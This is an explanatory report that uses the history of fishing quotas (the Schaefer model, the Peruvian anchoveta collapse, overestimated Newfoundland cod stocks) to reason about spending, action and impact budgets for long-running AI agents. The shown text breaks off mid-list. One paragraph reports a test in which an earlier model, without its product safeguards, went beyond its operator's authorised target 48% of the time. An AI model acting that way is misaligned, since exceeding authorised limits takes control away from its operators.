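# Resource and impact budgets for long-running AI agents: lessons from fishing quotas

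## What catch quotas and agent budgets limit

A fishing quota caps the weight of fish that fleets may take from a population in a season or a year. A budget for an AI agent caps what the software may spend, do or damage while it works on a task with little supervision. In both cases, someone has to set the cap in advance for an activity whose consequences nobody can model well. Fish live out of sight, and their numbers fluctuate with water temperature, food and predators. An agent acts on suppliers, colleagues, databases and other programs, and its operator cannot predict how they will all respond.

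Fisheries managers have been setting catch limits for about seventy years. After the Second World War they adopted a common target, the largest catch that a stock (a population of fish that managers treat as one unit) can supply year after year. Some fisheries did well under this target, but others collapsed, including the Peruvian anchoveta in the 1970s and the cod off Newfoundland in 1992, according to QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, a lecture from an online economics course. People who deploy AI agents have far less history to learn from. The detailed comparison between the two fields is this report's own argument and does not come from fisheries science or AI research.

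### From survey to quota

In the European Union, for example, the process of setting a quota draws on biological data that national research institutes gather at sea and on commercial boats' records of what they land. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), the scientific body that advises on north-east Atlantic stocks, uses both to judge the state of the main commercial stocks, according to The Fish Site, a trade news outlet. The resulting stock assessment is a statistical estimate of how much fish there is and how hard the fleets are fishing it. A survey vessel samples the stock by towing a net through the same waters each year, and if the haul halves, either the stock has halved or it has moved.

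National experts then review the assessment, and ICES recommends a maximum catch. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses this advice to propose a total allowable catch (TAC), the weight that all fleets together may take from the stock in the coming year. Eurofish's *The complex path from stock analyses to fishing quotas* describes this step as not entirely transparent and influenced by political considerations. According to *From data collection to quota decisions*, from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, the process speeds up after the summer and lobby groups try to influence it throughout. The member states' fisheries ministers agree on the final TAC in October for the Baltic and in December for the North Sea.

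The ministers can negotiate the total allowable catch (TAC) but not how it is split, because each country's share follows from historical agreements, as the Council of the EU's *How fishing catch limits and quotas are set* explains. A minister who wants more fish for the home fleet therefore has to raise the total for everyone. *Uncovering the EU member states most responsible for setting fishing quotas* reports that ministers set about six in ten TACs above the scientific advice between 2001 and 2019, although the excess shrank from 39% to 10% over the period. Once the total is set, each member state divides its share among its boats and has to make sure that they keep to it.

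A finished quota can therefore contain errors from both the assessment and the bargaining. It is also based on old data. The data predate the advice, the advice predates the autumn proposal, and the quota runs to the end of the following year, by which time the data are more than a year old. They become even older for deep-sea stocks, because ministers set those quotas only every second year.

### The Schaefer model

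To recommend a catch, scientists need a theory of how much fish a stock can spare. The simplest one in wide use dates from 1954, when the biologist Milner Schaefer built a model on the logistic curve of population growth. Tsikliras and Froese (2019) credit that work with the formal introduction of maximum sustainable yield (MSY), which they define as the highest theoretical catch that fleets can take continuously from a stock under average environmental conditions. A manual from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, lists Schaefer's among the most common models of its type. It is a single equation:

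dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − C

- B is the biomass, the total weight of the stock in tonnes, and dB/dt is its rate of change per year.
- r is the intrinsic growth rate: how fast, per year, a very small stock would grow with plenty of food and room.
- K is the carrying capacity, the biomass at which an unfished stock levels off.
- C is the catch, in tonnes per year.

The first term on the right is growth. A small stock has few spawners and adds little weight. A stock near K also adds little, because crowding and scarce food hold it back. Growth peaks somewhere in between. A catch is sustainable when it exactly cancels growth, so that dB/dt = 0 and

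C = rB(1 − B/K).

The largest such catch occurs where the derivative of the right-hand side with respect to B is zero. That gives r(1 − 2B/K) = 0, so B = K/2. Substituting K/2 into the formula gives C = r × K/2 × 1/2, so MSY = rK/4. Fishing mortality, F, is the rate at which fishing removes fish, which in this model is the catch divided by the biomass. At the maximum, F = (rK/4) ÷ (K/2) = r/2.

A stock with r = 0.4 a year and K = 1,000,000 tonnes produces its largest surplus at 500,000 tonnes, where it adds 0.4 × 500,000 × 0.5 = 100,000 tonnes a year. Catching that surplus, the MSY, means taking a fifth of the standing stock each year (F = 0.2). The surplus falls to 64,000 tonnes a year when the stock is at either 800,000 or 200,000 tonnes. A manager who knows only that the fleet has been landing 64,000 tonnes a year without trouble therefore cannot tell which of these two sizes the stock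 is.

QuantEcon derives the same maximum from fishing effort. It sets the catch equal to qeB, where e is effort (in boat-days, say) and q is the fraction of the stock that one unit of effort removes. F is then qe, and the effort that yields the maximum is r/2q. A manager can therefore aim at the MSY by capping either tonnes caught or boat-days, and the EU's ministers have the power to do either. The choice makes no difference in the model, but it matters a great deal in real fisheries.

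Scientists cannot observe r or K directly, so they infer them from past catches and an index of abundance, often the catch per day of fishing. If the true r in the example is 0.3, the MSY is 75,000 tonnes, and a fixed quota at the estimated maximum leaves no margin for the error. This weakness was central to the Peruvian anchoveta case. The later remedy was a buffer between the estimated limit and the permitted catch. The model also treats the stock as a single total weight, without distinguishing young fish from old, and it holds r and K constant even when ocean conditions change.

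The model can still be useful. QuantEcon cites the lingcod of the US Pacific coast as a success. Fishing pressure there rose above the MSY level in the early 1970s and stayed above it for nearly three decades, and by 1993 biomass had fallen to about 27% of the level that supports the MSY. Managers declared the stock overfished in 1999 and cut catches sharply. Biomass was back at the MSY level by 2004, and managers declared the stock rebuilt a year later, ahead of schedule. Luck contributed, because an unusually large number of young fish survived from 1999, and the fleet was also under wider restrictions covering the whole group of bottom-dwelling species. The case is therefore better evidence for the model's prediction that a stock recovers when fishing is reduced than for any particular number.

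### What a long-running agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools that act on the outside world, such as tools for running code, sending messages or placing orders. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer supplied with parts. When a part runs low, the agent gets quotes, picks a supplier, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for delivery. The agent acts in short bursts and spends most of the time waiting.

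For budgeting purposes, a long-running agent is one that pursues a goal for days or weeks and takes many actions between human checks. The parts buyer qualifies, although it is idle for most of the month. So do the dozens of Claude agents that Anthropic ran, largely autonomously, for about eleven days in 2026. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), they produced roughly 13 million lines of code while writing a computer-checked version of the theorem's proof. Some runs may soon have no planned end. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing a mode for its coding agent, Codex, in which the agent creates follow-up tasks for itself and works until someone puts it to sleep, according to Slashdot's summary of a Wired report, *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026).

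People usually quote a different figure for agents, the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. The figure is easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that it measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

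Agents score much lower on everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data that OpenAI and Google had published with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's real-world horizon and 41 times longer than Google's, and Faisal gives the real-world figures as about 16 minutes and nine minutes. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. The gap exists partly because METR's established test tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while real work depends on context that nobody wrote down. METR itself finds that agents do worse on messier tasks. Someone setting a limit can use the benchmark to judge how large a task an agent can complete, and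 the workplace figure to judge how often it will fail at a much smaller one.

### Why the effects are hard to foresee

Conditions can change while an agent waits. In Prakash's example, the supplier may raise the price after the order, ask a question or never answer. Messages can arrive late, twice or not at all. If a confirmation goes missing and the agent orders again, the factory may get two deliveries while its manager expects one. This can happen even when each step is reasonable given what the agent could see at the time.

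Agents can also fail without anyone noticing. Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, examined developers' accounts of agents that had built complex software over hours or days without help. He found that when the runs really had been unattended, the work was unreliable. Mutation testing, in which a tester plants small faults in a program to see whether its checks catch them, usually pointed to a high chance that the code was broken without the owner knowing. Gorman concludes that reliable long unattended runs are highly improbable. That is too strong as a general rule, since the Fermat agents managed eleven days, but they had a proof checker to test their output. Agents that make purchases or answer customers' letters have no equivalent.

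An agent's behaviour can also change when its model is replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target its operator authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the released product, did so 48% of the time, and its successor GPT-6 Astra never did. An operator who had estimated an agent's likely side effects from the older model's record would have had the wrong figure once the new model replaced it. In this case the estimate would have been too high, but after another upgrade it could be too low.

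### Resource, action and impact budgets

An operator can cap three different things. Suppose the manufacturer wants to limit its parts-buying agent.

A resource budget caps what the agent consumes, such as money, computing time or tokens (the fragments of text that providers count and bill for). The manufacturer might allow $200 of computing a day.

An action budget caps how many actions of a given kind the agent may take in a period. For example, it might allow at most ten purchase orders a week.

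An impact budget caps the estimated harm or change that the agent's actions cause. Here the rule might be that the agent's orders may cost the company and its suppliers no more than $20,000 a month in surplus parts, late fees and stopped production lines.

The resource budget is easy to run because a meter already exists. The provider counts every token in order to send a bill, so the operator can know the total almost at once and cut the agent off when it reaches the cap. Unfortunately the total has little to do with harm. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in bills for coding agents, and a day like that may hurt nobody except whoever pays. Deleting the only copy of a customer database takes one short command and costs a fraction of a cent. (Money is a partial exception, since an agent that overspends has at least done that much damage, and deployed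 agents do overrun their limits.)

An impact budget, by contrast, caps what the operator cares about, but no meter for it exists. To put a figure on the harm from one bad order, someone has to work out what would have happened without it, trace who was harmed, and decide what a day's stoppage at another firm is worth. Some of the answers are not available until weeks after the order. An AI model could make the estimate, but models are still weak at this sort of judgement. Faisal reports that when METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, its staff found none good enough to use, although the best recent attempt came close.

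An action budget falls between these. Purchase orders are easy to count, and ten can generally do more damage than one, but an order for a box of screws counts the same as an order for a year's supply of steel.

Fisheries have close counterparts to all of these. A cap on boat-days limits what the fleet puts in, like a resource budget. A quota in tonnes limits what the fleet does, and inspectors can check it by weighing fish on the quay. Managers care about the effect on the stock, and to measure that they need F, which they get by dividing the catch by an estimate of the biomass. In the worked example, the same catch of 100,000 tonnes means an F of 0.2 if the stock stands at 500,000 tonnes and 0.4 if it stands at 250,000. Fisheries scientists have an equation that connects the catch to the stock. No one has written a comparable equation connecting an agent's tokens or orders to the harm they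 do, and it is not obvious that one exists.

### Four questions for each case

Fisheries and agent systems differ in so many ways that a loose comparison could support nearly any lesson. The same four questions therefore apply to every case:

1. What did the limit cap: an input, an activity or an effect?
2. How did people estimate the number, and from what data?
3. What happened when the estimate was wrong?
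4. How soon did anyone know?

The last is easy to overlook, and it may matter most. A badly wrong estimate does limited damage if someone discovers the error within a week. The lingcod stock reached its low point in 1993, but managers didn't formally declare it overfished until six years later. Agents act faster than fish breed, and they also change faster. If the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.6 months, an operator who took a year to discover that a limit was wrong would by then be applying it to agents capable of tasks about ten times as long.

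## Peruvian anchoveta: a quota set at the estimated maximum

The Peruvian anchoveta is a small anchovy that feeds on plankton in the cold, nutrient-rich water welling up along Peru's coast. Few of those caught are older than three. Until the 1950s its main predators were other fish and seabirds, and Peru earned more from selling the birds' droppings (guano) as fertiliser than from the anchoveta itself. That changed when Peru's canners, who had expanded during the Second World War to export tuna and bonito, lost their foreign customers and began grinding anchoveta into fishmeal. The catch then doubled every year, from 100,000 tonnes in 1955 to 3.3 million in 1960, according to *The Lessons of the Peruvian Anchoveta Fishery* (Clark). *Stock Assessment of the Peruvian Anchovy* (Boerema and Gulland, 1973) reports that by 1964 the catch had reached 8 million tonnes and Peru was landing more fish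 than any other country.

### How the quota reached ten million tonnes

Peru founded a marine research institute, now called IMARPE, in 1960, and the FAO advised it from the start. (Clark, the source for this history, worked for the FAO but also criticizes the advisers.) The institute kept monthly records of landings and of fishing effort, which scientists measured as the tonnage of the boats multiplied by their months or trips at sea. The first assessment, in 1965, found that a catch of 8 million tonnes a year already fully or almost fully exploited the stock. For the next few years the government held the catch to about that level with quotas and closed seasons.

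Several scientists, including Milner Schaefer, then fitted Schaefer-type models to the catch and effort records. They estimated the MSY at around 10 million tonnes, and expert panels convened by the FAO later got the same estimate from more years of data. That figure included both the fleet's catch and the fish eaten by guano birds. In 1965 an El Niño, in which the upwelling stops and warm water reaches the coast, had killed about three-quarters of the birds. With so few birds left eating anchoveta, the fleet could take nearly the whole surplus, and in 1968 the government raised the quota to about 10 million tonnes.

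Boerema and Gulland give the sustainable yield as 8 to 10 million tonnes under average conditions, a range that includes the commonly quoted 9.5 million. The quota was therefore at the top of the range, with no buffer below the estimated limit. In 1970 the fleet landed 12.3 million tonnes, 23% more than the panels' figure of 10 million and 29% more than 9.5 million.

The true catch was higher still, because pumps crushed many small fish and factories under-reported others. The uncounted share had probably grown, because the catch had shifted from mostly adults to mostly recruits (young fish entering the fishery). A constant share would have mattered little, since scientists had estimated the MSY from the same incomplete landings data.

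### The collapse of 1972

At the end of 1971 the fishery looked like a model of successful management, at least biologically. Early in 1972 it became clear that almost no young fish had joined the stock. A severe El Niño then crowded the remaining adults against the coast. By March, when a two-month summer closure was due to end, IMARPE could see the shortage of young fish and recommended keeping the fishery shut to protect the spawners. The government let the boats fish until June, and they took about 4.5 million tonnes. By the middle of the year only a small part of the stock seemed to be left.

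The 1973 catch was 1.5 million tonnes. Landings recovered to between 3 and 4 million in the next three years, then stayed below 1.4 million from 1977 to 1981.

### What caused it

The most direct evidence for overfishing comes from the 1972 season, when the fleet went against the institute's advice and caught millions of tonnes of adult fish from a stock that was not replacing them. The evidence from earlier years is weaker. Fishing caused about half of all anchoveta deaths, which scientists then considered the best level, and the spawning stock probably grew between 1965 and 1971. The high catch of 1970 is therefore unlikely to have depleted the stock on its own.

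There is also a good case for warm water as a cause, but the 1972 El Niño cannot explain the missing recruits, because recruitment had failed before it began. A slower change in the ocean might explain them. Sharp and McLain's *Fisheries, El Niño-Southern Oscillation and Upper-Ocean Temperature Records* compares temperature series with catches and with samples of fish eggs and larvae, and argues that the collapse began as early as 1968, as part of a long coastal warming. Egg surveys from 1965 to 1971 also support an early start, since they show a steep decline in spawning, although Clark puts little trust in them. The El Niño may also have killed adults directly. Clark inferred from the catch records that a whole year-class had died, but nobody saw masses of dead fish.

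Clark also raises the possibility that few adults had been dying of natural causes since 1965. In that case, the stock may have been unusually large when the plankton vanished, and a bigger catch in 1971 would have left fewer fish to starve. The available data could not rule this out.

The excess of boats and factories is harder to connect to the loss of fish. The quota applied to the whole fleet, and the companies with the most capacity got the largest shares, so every company had a reason to build more. By 1971 the industry was using only about half of its capacity. The excess wasted money but did not add to the catch as long as the quota held. It may have mattered in 1972, because a fleet that size can catch a great deal in three months, and because the government may have been reluctant to close one of the country's two largest earners of foreign exchange. Clark doesn't say why the government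 overruled its scientists, so this is a guess.

The scientists had assumed constant growth and carrying capacity in their models, which they fitted to years when recruitment happened to be steady. They also used the catch per trip as an index of abundance. In warm summers the anchoveta bunch together near the shore and boats fill quickly, so a good catch per trip can mean either many fish or crowded ones. This explains why the estimate of 10 million tonnes included no warning that it might suddenly stop being true. Clark concludes that averaging over such different periods can be useless or even dangerous.

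These causes are compatible, and the record does not show how much each contributed. But bad modelling cannot excuse the decision of March 1972. The institute had noticed by then that recruitment had failed, and no rule required the government to act on it.

### A fixed catch compared with a fixed rate

The damage from an overestimate depends on the form of the limit. Suppose managers of the stock in the worked example (r = 0.4 a year, K = 1,000,000 tonnes, MSY = 100,000 tonnes) aim 30% too high, which is roughly how far the 1970 catch exceeded 9.5 million tonnes.

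If managers fix the catch, the quota is 130,000 tonnes a year. The stock's growth never exceeds 100,000 tonnes a year, so no equilibrium exists. Starting from K/2, the stock loses 30,000 tonnes in the first year and more each year after, because a smaller stock grows less. It reaches zero after 9.8 years.

If they fix the fishing rate instead, F is 0.26 where it should be 0.2. The stock settles where growth equals catch:

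rB(1 − B/K) = FB, so B = K(1 − F/r) = 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.65) = 350,000 tonnes.

The yield there is 0.26 × 350,000 = 91,000 tonnes a year, a loss of 9%. More generally, a rate that is wrong by a fraction e gives a long-run yield of (1 − e²) × MSY, so an error of 30% reduces the yield by 0.3², or 9%. Both policies allow the same catch on the first day.

| Year | Stock, fixed catch (tonnes) | Stock, fixed rate (tonnes) | Annual catch at the fixed rate (tonnes) |
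|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 130,000 |
| 3 | 407,000 | 436,000 | 113,000 |
| 5 | 333,000 | 411,000 | 107,000 |
| 8 | 171,000 | 388,000 | 101,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 378,000 | 98,000 |

The fixed rate is safer because it cuts the catch as the stock falls, but managers usually apply it to an estimate of the biomass. If the estimate stays at 500,000 tonnes while the real stock shrinks, the quota stays at 0.26 × 500,000 = 130,000 tonnes, as it would under a fixed catch. The error can also take years to show. After three years the two stocks in the table differ by about 7%, less than the observation error of 10 to 15% that IMARPE's scientists now give for their surveys.

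A cap on boat-days can limit the share of the stock caught without an estimate of the stock's size, but only while the fish remain equally easy to catch. When warm water pushes anchoveta into a narrow strip along the shore, the same fishing effort takes a larger share of them, at a time when the stock is least able to withstand it.

A fixed rate also doesn't protect a stock whose growth has slowed. If r fell to 0.2 in a run of bad years, the stock would have no equilibrium above zero even at the originally correct rate of F = 0.2, and it would decline for as long as the bad years lasted.

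The parts-buying agent is allowed to cost the manufacturer and its suppliers $20,000 a month, which is a fixed catch in this sense. The agent could keep doing $20,000 of damage a month to a firm that was already running out of cash. A cap set as a share of the firm's remaining reserves would shrink as the reserves did, but only if someone kept the reserves figure up to date.

### Larkin's case against MSY

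In *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield* (1977), the Canadian fisheries biologist Peter Larkin argued that fishing at the maximum causes problems even when the estimate is correct. It removes most of the older fish, so the next generation depends on a few young year-classes, and a couple of bad spawning years can do lasting harm. Where one fleet catches several local populations together, a rate that suits the productive ones can wipe out the others. Fleets also cannot take the maximum from every species at once when some of them eat each other. The largest catch is seldom the most profitable, because the last few tonnes are expensive to find.

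Much of this applies to the anchoveta fishery. By the late 1960s the fleet was catching mostly recruits (young fish that had just become large enough to catch), the estimated maximum included fish that the guano birds needed for food, and half the industry's capacity was idle.

Defenders of MSY stopped treating it as a target. The fisheries scientist Pamela Mace argued in 2001 that managers should treat the fishing rate that produces the MSY as an upper limit and aim below it, an approach that international fisheries law had by then begun to adopt. In the worked example, this gives up little catch. At 30% below the MSY rate, F is 0.14, the stock settles at 650,000 tonnes and the yield is 91,000 tonnes, the same as at 30% above the MSY rate. Fishing pressure is little more than half as high as in the overshoot case, and the stock is nearly twice as large.

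The reply is convincing on the risk of overshooting and on cost. It answers Larkin's points about mixed populations and predators less well, since a limit calculated for one stock still does not account for the others. It also leaves open how managers should estimate the limit when conditions change. IMARPE still calculates MSY levels for the anchoveta, and *Evaluación alternativa de anchoveta usando un modelo estocástico* (2021) found that in recent years the spawning stock had stayed above its MSY level and fishing had stayed below its own. The institute planned another version of the model with several environmental regimes, which is close to what Clark had called for in the 1970s.

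### How Peru sets quotas now

Peru no longer bases its anchoveta quota on an average year. The main fishery, off the north and centre of the country, normally has two seasons, and the production ministry sets a separate quota for each. Castillo, Bouchon and colleagues (2024) describe the process from inside IMARPE in *Actores que intervienen en las recomendaciones de la cuota de pesca*. Before a season, research ships send sound pulses into the water, and the institute estimates the biomass from the echoes. In August and September it also counts eggs to estimate the spawning stock. It then gives the ministry a table of possible quotas under four scenarios for ocean conditions, with a maximum exploitation rate (the share of the stock caught) of 0.35 and an allowance for the fish that must remain.

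The ministry can end a season before boats reach the quota if they catch too many juveniles, if spawning begins or if the ocean becomes abnormally warm. Since 2009 each vessel has had its own share of the quota, which ended the race for fish that had rewarded the largest fleets.

The ministry is free to depart from the table and often does, so the rule is weaker than its wording suggests. Castillo and colleagues found that the ministry set a quota above the recommended one in five of the eight seasons from 2019 to 2022, and below it in the other three.

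For the first season of 2026, the ministry set a quota of 1.9 million tonnes, down from 3 million a year earlier, according to SeafoodSource's *Peru ends North-Central anchovy season after lengthy pause* (2026). It halted fishing on 24 April for about ten days to protect spawning and undersized fish, as reported in WeAreAquaculture's *The first anchovy fishing season 2026 in north-central Peru has been suspended* (2026). On 10 June it stopped the fleet again because of an El Niño, first for 15 days and then indefinitely.

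WeAreAquaculture's *Peru ends first 2026 anchovy fishing season amid persistently warm waters* (2026) describes a four-day survey that 22 industrial vessels carried out in mid-August under IMARPE's direction. Juveniles made up 65% of the fish they found, and the ministry ended the season. The fleet had caught 471,000 tonnes, about a quarter of its quota, and more than half of the catch was juveniles.

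The ministry then cancelled the second season. *Perú no autoriza la segunda temporada de pesca de anchoveta* (Belaich, 2026) reports that a new survey, early in the southern spring, put the biomass at 5.12 million tonnes, 27.9% less than in the summer and 22.8% below the 1996–2025 average for winter and spring. Based on total biomass alone, the maximum exploitation rate would have allowed a catch of about 1.8 million tonnes. But juveniles made up 65% of the weight, so a catch of that size would have about equalled the weight of all the adults in the stock.

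Some of the fall may have occurred because the fish moved. *Produce descarta segunda temporada de anchoveta* (Peláez, 2026) reports that the warm water had driven the anchoveta closer to shore, further south and deeper. An acoustic survey can miss fish that have moved in these ways. If this one did, the ministry gave up catch it could safely have allowed.

Such caution is expensive. Cancelling a season in 2023 cost Peru more than $1.4 billion in exports, according to SeafoodSource, and the industry's association now warns of a stoppage until 2027, according to Gestión's *Produce descarta segunda temporada de pesca de anchoveta* (2026). But the ministry acted quickly. The survey data ran to 7 October and the decision was public by 16 October, whereas in 1972 the boats kept fishing for about three months after the institute's warning.

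## Northern cod: quotas set from overestimated stock

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland. In summer they come close to the coast, where inshore crews catch them with traps, nets and lines. In winter they gather on the offshore banks before spawning. *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), a report to Canada's fisheries minister, puts the catch at about 250,000 tonnes a year in the century before 1950. European trawlers then began to fish the winter gatherings. The catch reached 810,000 tonnes in 1968, but ten years later it was below 140,000 tonnes.

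Canada took control of the fishery in 1977 by extending its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles. Its scientists chose a fishing rate with a margin below the estimated maximum, whereas Peru's advisers had aimed for the maximum itself. For the first six years, the Canadian scientists aimed lower still. The stock collapsed anyway. The scientists had applied a cautious rate to an estimate of the stock that was much too high, and after they found the error, ministers kept setting quotas far above the target.

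### The target rate

The target, known as F0.1, comes from a curve of yield per recruit. This is the weight of fish that the fleet eventually lands for each young fish entering the fishery, plotted against fishing mortality. The curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens, because a fleet that fishes harder catches more of the cod before they have grown. F0.1 is the rate at which the slope has dropped to a tenth of its value at the origin. For northern cod that was F = 0.20, which removes 18% of the harvestable biomass in a year, as Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich explain in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?*

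The two numbers differ because F here is an instantaneous rate, which acts all year on a shrinking number of fish. In the Schaefer example, F was the catch divided by the biomass. If nothing else kills the fish, a fraction e^(−F) of them survives the year, so at F = 0.2 the fleet catches 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. At F = 0.45, the rate Harris later estimated, it catches 36%.

*Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, by Baird, Bishop and Murphy, is the government assessors' own account of what followed. From 1977 scientists advised catches at 80% of the target rate, to let the spawning biomass recover to between 1.2 and 1.8 million tonnes. In 1983 they thought it had recovered and began advising catches at the full rate.

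### Estimating the stock from the catch

Assessors couldn't count the cod directly, so they estimated the stock from the catch. If fleets caught a million fish born in 1970 over the life of that year-class, it must have started with at least those million fish plus those that died of other causes. The assessors assumed that these natural deaths took a constant share each year. The method works well for year-classes that have already passed through the fishery, but for fish still in the sea it needs a figure for how many survive today. Quotas depend on stock estimates for the latest years. *Consistency of Some Northwest Atlantic Groundfish Stock Assessments* (Sinclair, Gascon and colleagues, 1990) explains that these estimates are highly sensitive to the figure for survivors, while estimates for earlier years are not.

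The assessors chose the number of survivors that best matched an independent index of abundance. They had two such indices, the trawlers' catch rate and the government's autumn research survey. The catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, while the survey always implied a smaller stock. Different statistical criteria favoured different answers, and the assessors had no reason to trust one index over the other, so they usually picked a stock size halfway between the two estimates.

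Taking the midpoint between the two indices is sensible if both err at random, but if one is biased, the midpoint keeps half of that bias every year.

### Why trawler catch rates stayed high

Anyone who uses catch rates as an index must assume that U = qB, where U is the catch per day of fishing and q is again the share of the stock that one day removes. If the stock B falls from 1,000,000 to 600,000 tonnes while q rises by two-thirds, U does not change.

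Off Newfoundland, q rose partly because the trawlers fished dense winter gatherings, where a skipper who had found a shoal could fill the net about as fast whether ten shoals remained or five. (The anchoveta crowding against the Peruvian coast had the same effect on catch per trip.) Better boats also raised q. FRCC's *Learning from History* (1996), a review by the council that advised the minister on conservation, describes how owners replaced old wooden side trawlers with steel and fibreglass stern trawlers full of electronics for navigating and finding fish. Rising catch rates encouraged this investment, which then pushed them higher, and critics cited them as proof that the assessments were too gloomy.

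Scientists can correct for some of this. Murphy and Shelton (1997) write in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance* that the simple ratio of catch to effort is most appropriate when vessels, gear, areas and seasons make no significant difference. The assessors standardised their catch rates from 1980, but Baird and colleagues later concluded that part of the rise since 1978 still reflected a more efficient fleet, and they dropped 1978 to 1982 from the index.

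The inshore crews, by contrast, used traps and gillnets, which catch only fish that swim into them, and from 1982 fewer cod arrived. This did not prove that the stock was shrinking, because cold water can also keep cod away from the coast. Officials gave that explanation at the time.

An AI agent's success rate could similarly mislead its operator. The manufacturer might judge the health of its supply base by the share of orders that its parts-buying agent fills on time. The agent can search hundreds of catalogues in a minute and will usually find a supplier with the part in stock, so the share may stay near 100% while more and more suppliers refuse to deal with the company. A monthly call to the same twenty suppliers would be slower and cruder, but it would serve the same purpose as the research survey.

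### Retrospective patterns

Each new year of data also changes the estimates for earlier years. When these revisions are consistently in the same direction, the assessment has a retrospective pattern. In the invented example below, the true stock falls by 50,000 tonnes a year. Every assessment overestimates the current year by 40% and the previous year by 20%, and estimates older years correctly. All figures are in thousands of tonnes.

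| Year | True stock | Assessed in year 1 | Assessed in year 2 | Assessed in year 3 | Assessed in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 980 | 840 | 700 | 700 |
| 2 | 650 | – | 910 | 780 | 650 |
| 3 | 600 | – | – | 840 | 720 |
| 4 | 550 | – | – | – | 770 |

Each new assessment, read alone, shows a stock that has just grown. A manager can see the decline only by comparing successive assessments. In year 1, a quota of 18% of the estimated stock comes to 176,000 tonnes, which is 25% of the actual stock.

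Sinclair and colleagues tested seven north-west Atlantic stocks for this pattern by repeating their assessments with progressively shorter runs of data. More than three-quarters of the estimates were higher than those from the full data. For the final year of each assessment, the middle half of the estimates ranged from about right to 80% too high. Northern cod had the pattern too, though its deviations were among the smallest once the scientists used a consistent method. The choice of index mattered more, since calibrating with catch rates alone gave fishing mortalities 40–70% below the later figures, while calibrating with the survey alone gave mortalities 30–40% too high for 1983 to 1985.

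In simulations, the team reproduced the overestimates by misreporting the catch or by assuming the wrong natural mortality while fishing pressure was changing. So a retrospective pattern is good evidence that something is wrong with an assessment, but it doesn't identify the fault. The team also warned that a formulation can give consistent answers that are wrong, which matters again in 2026.

Estimates of the harm an agent causes probably follow a similar pattern. Complaints and late fees arrive weeks after the orders that led to them, so the first estimate for any month will tend to be too low. An operator can easily measure this error by keeping every month's first estimate and comparing it with the revised figure six months later, but few people keep superseded estimates.

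### The warnings of 1986

By 1986 inshore crews were blaming offshore trawlers for their poor catches. The fisheries department's Newfoundland office met in October to discuss the discrepancy and put a list of questions to CAFSAC, the committee of government scientists that advised on quotas. Hutchings and colleagues reconstruct the episode from memos and committee papers.

George Winters, who headed another division in the same office, argued in a memo that the assessors had overestimated the stock since 1977 because they relied too much on trawler catch rates. He said they had assumed that the true stock size lay between their two indices, and had never seriously considered that both might err in the same direction or that one might be wrong. Winters also found that inshore catches fell when the offshore fleet took a larger share of the stock, and he blamed years of bad quota advice.

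Keats and colleagues at Memorial University of Newfoundland reached a similar conclusion in a review for an association of inshore fishermen. The department dismissed the review as superficial work, written in four weeks to suit its sponsor.

In its response, CAFSAC agreed with the critics on the main point. It found that earlier assessments had overestimated the stock in every year since 1977, and that catches at the target rate should have been 30–70% lower than it had advised. Fishing mortality had been roughly double the target. Yet the committee described the uncertainty as normal for cod stocks in the region and repeated that June's estimate of stock growth. It recommended research on the effects of fishing, but the department did not carry out most of it before the next assessment. The department never publicly acknowledged that its own committee shared the Keats review's concerns.

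Then the autumn survey of 1986 found far more cod than any before it, which brought the survey results close to what the catch rates indicated. Hutchings and colleagues point out that no cod stock could have grown that much in a year. But the assessors had some reason to believe the new count. The bottom water in 1984 and 1985 had been the coldest in the series, and some lightly fished flatfish had also declined in those surveys, so the low cod counts from those years might have been wrong. Later work confirmed that those two counts were too low, but the 1986 count was too high by a much larger margin.

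The 1987 assessment put the biomass at about 1.5 million tonnes and the 1988 catch at the target fishing rate at about 290,000 tonnes (Baird and colleagues also give it as 266,000). A later assessment put the 1986 biomass at about 60% of that earlier biomass estimate. At that size, a quota meant to take 18% of the stock would take 30%.

### How 100,000 tonnes became 190,000

By early 1989, two more years of data and a less subjective way of fitting the model had settled the question. The scientists now estimated that fishing at the target rate would yield 125,000 tonnes that year, less than half the previous quota. The government set the quota at 235,000 tonnes. It had some justification, because the assessors projected that a catch of that size would leave the biomass about the same a year later.

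Harris's panel estimated in its February 1990 report that fishing mortality had been at least double the target since 1977 and was now 0.45 or more. It urged an immediate cut to 0.30, then to 0.20 as soon as feasible. The panel blamed "false data signals" and overconfident scientists. It also suspected that officials were too convinced their strategy was working to take the inshore fishermen's doubts seriously. Even so, the panel saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival.

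CAFSAC then listed three options for 1991:

- 100,000 tonnes, the catch at the target rate;
- 150,000 tonnes, halfway between that and the existing quota of 200,000;
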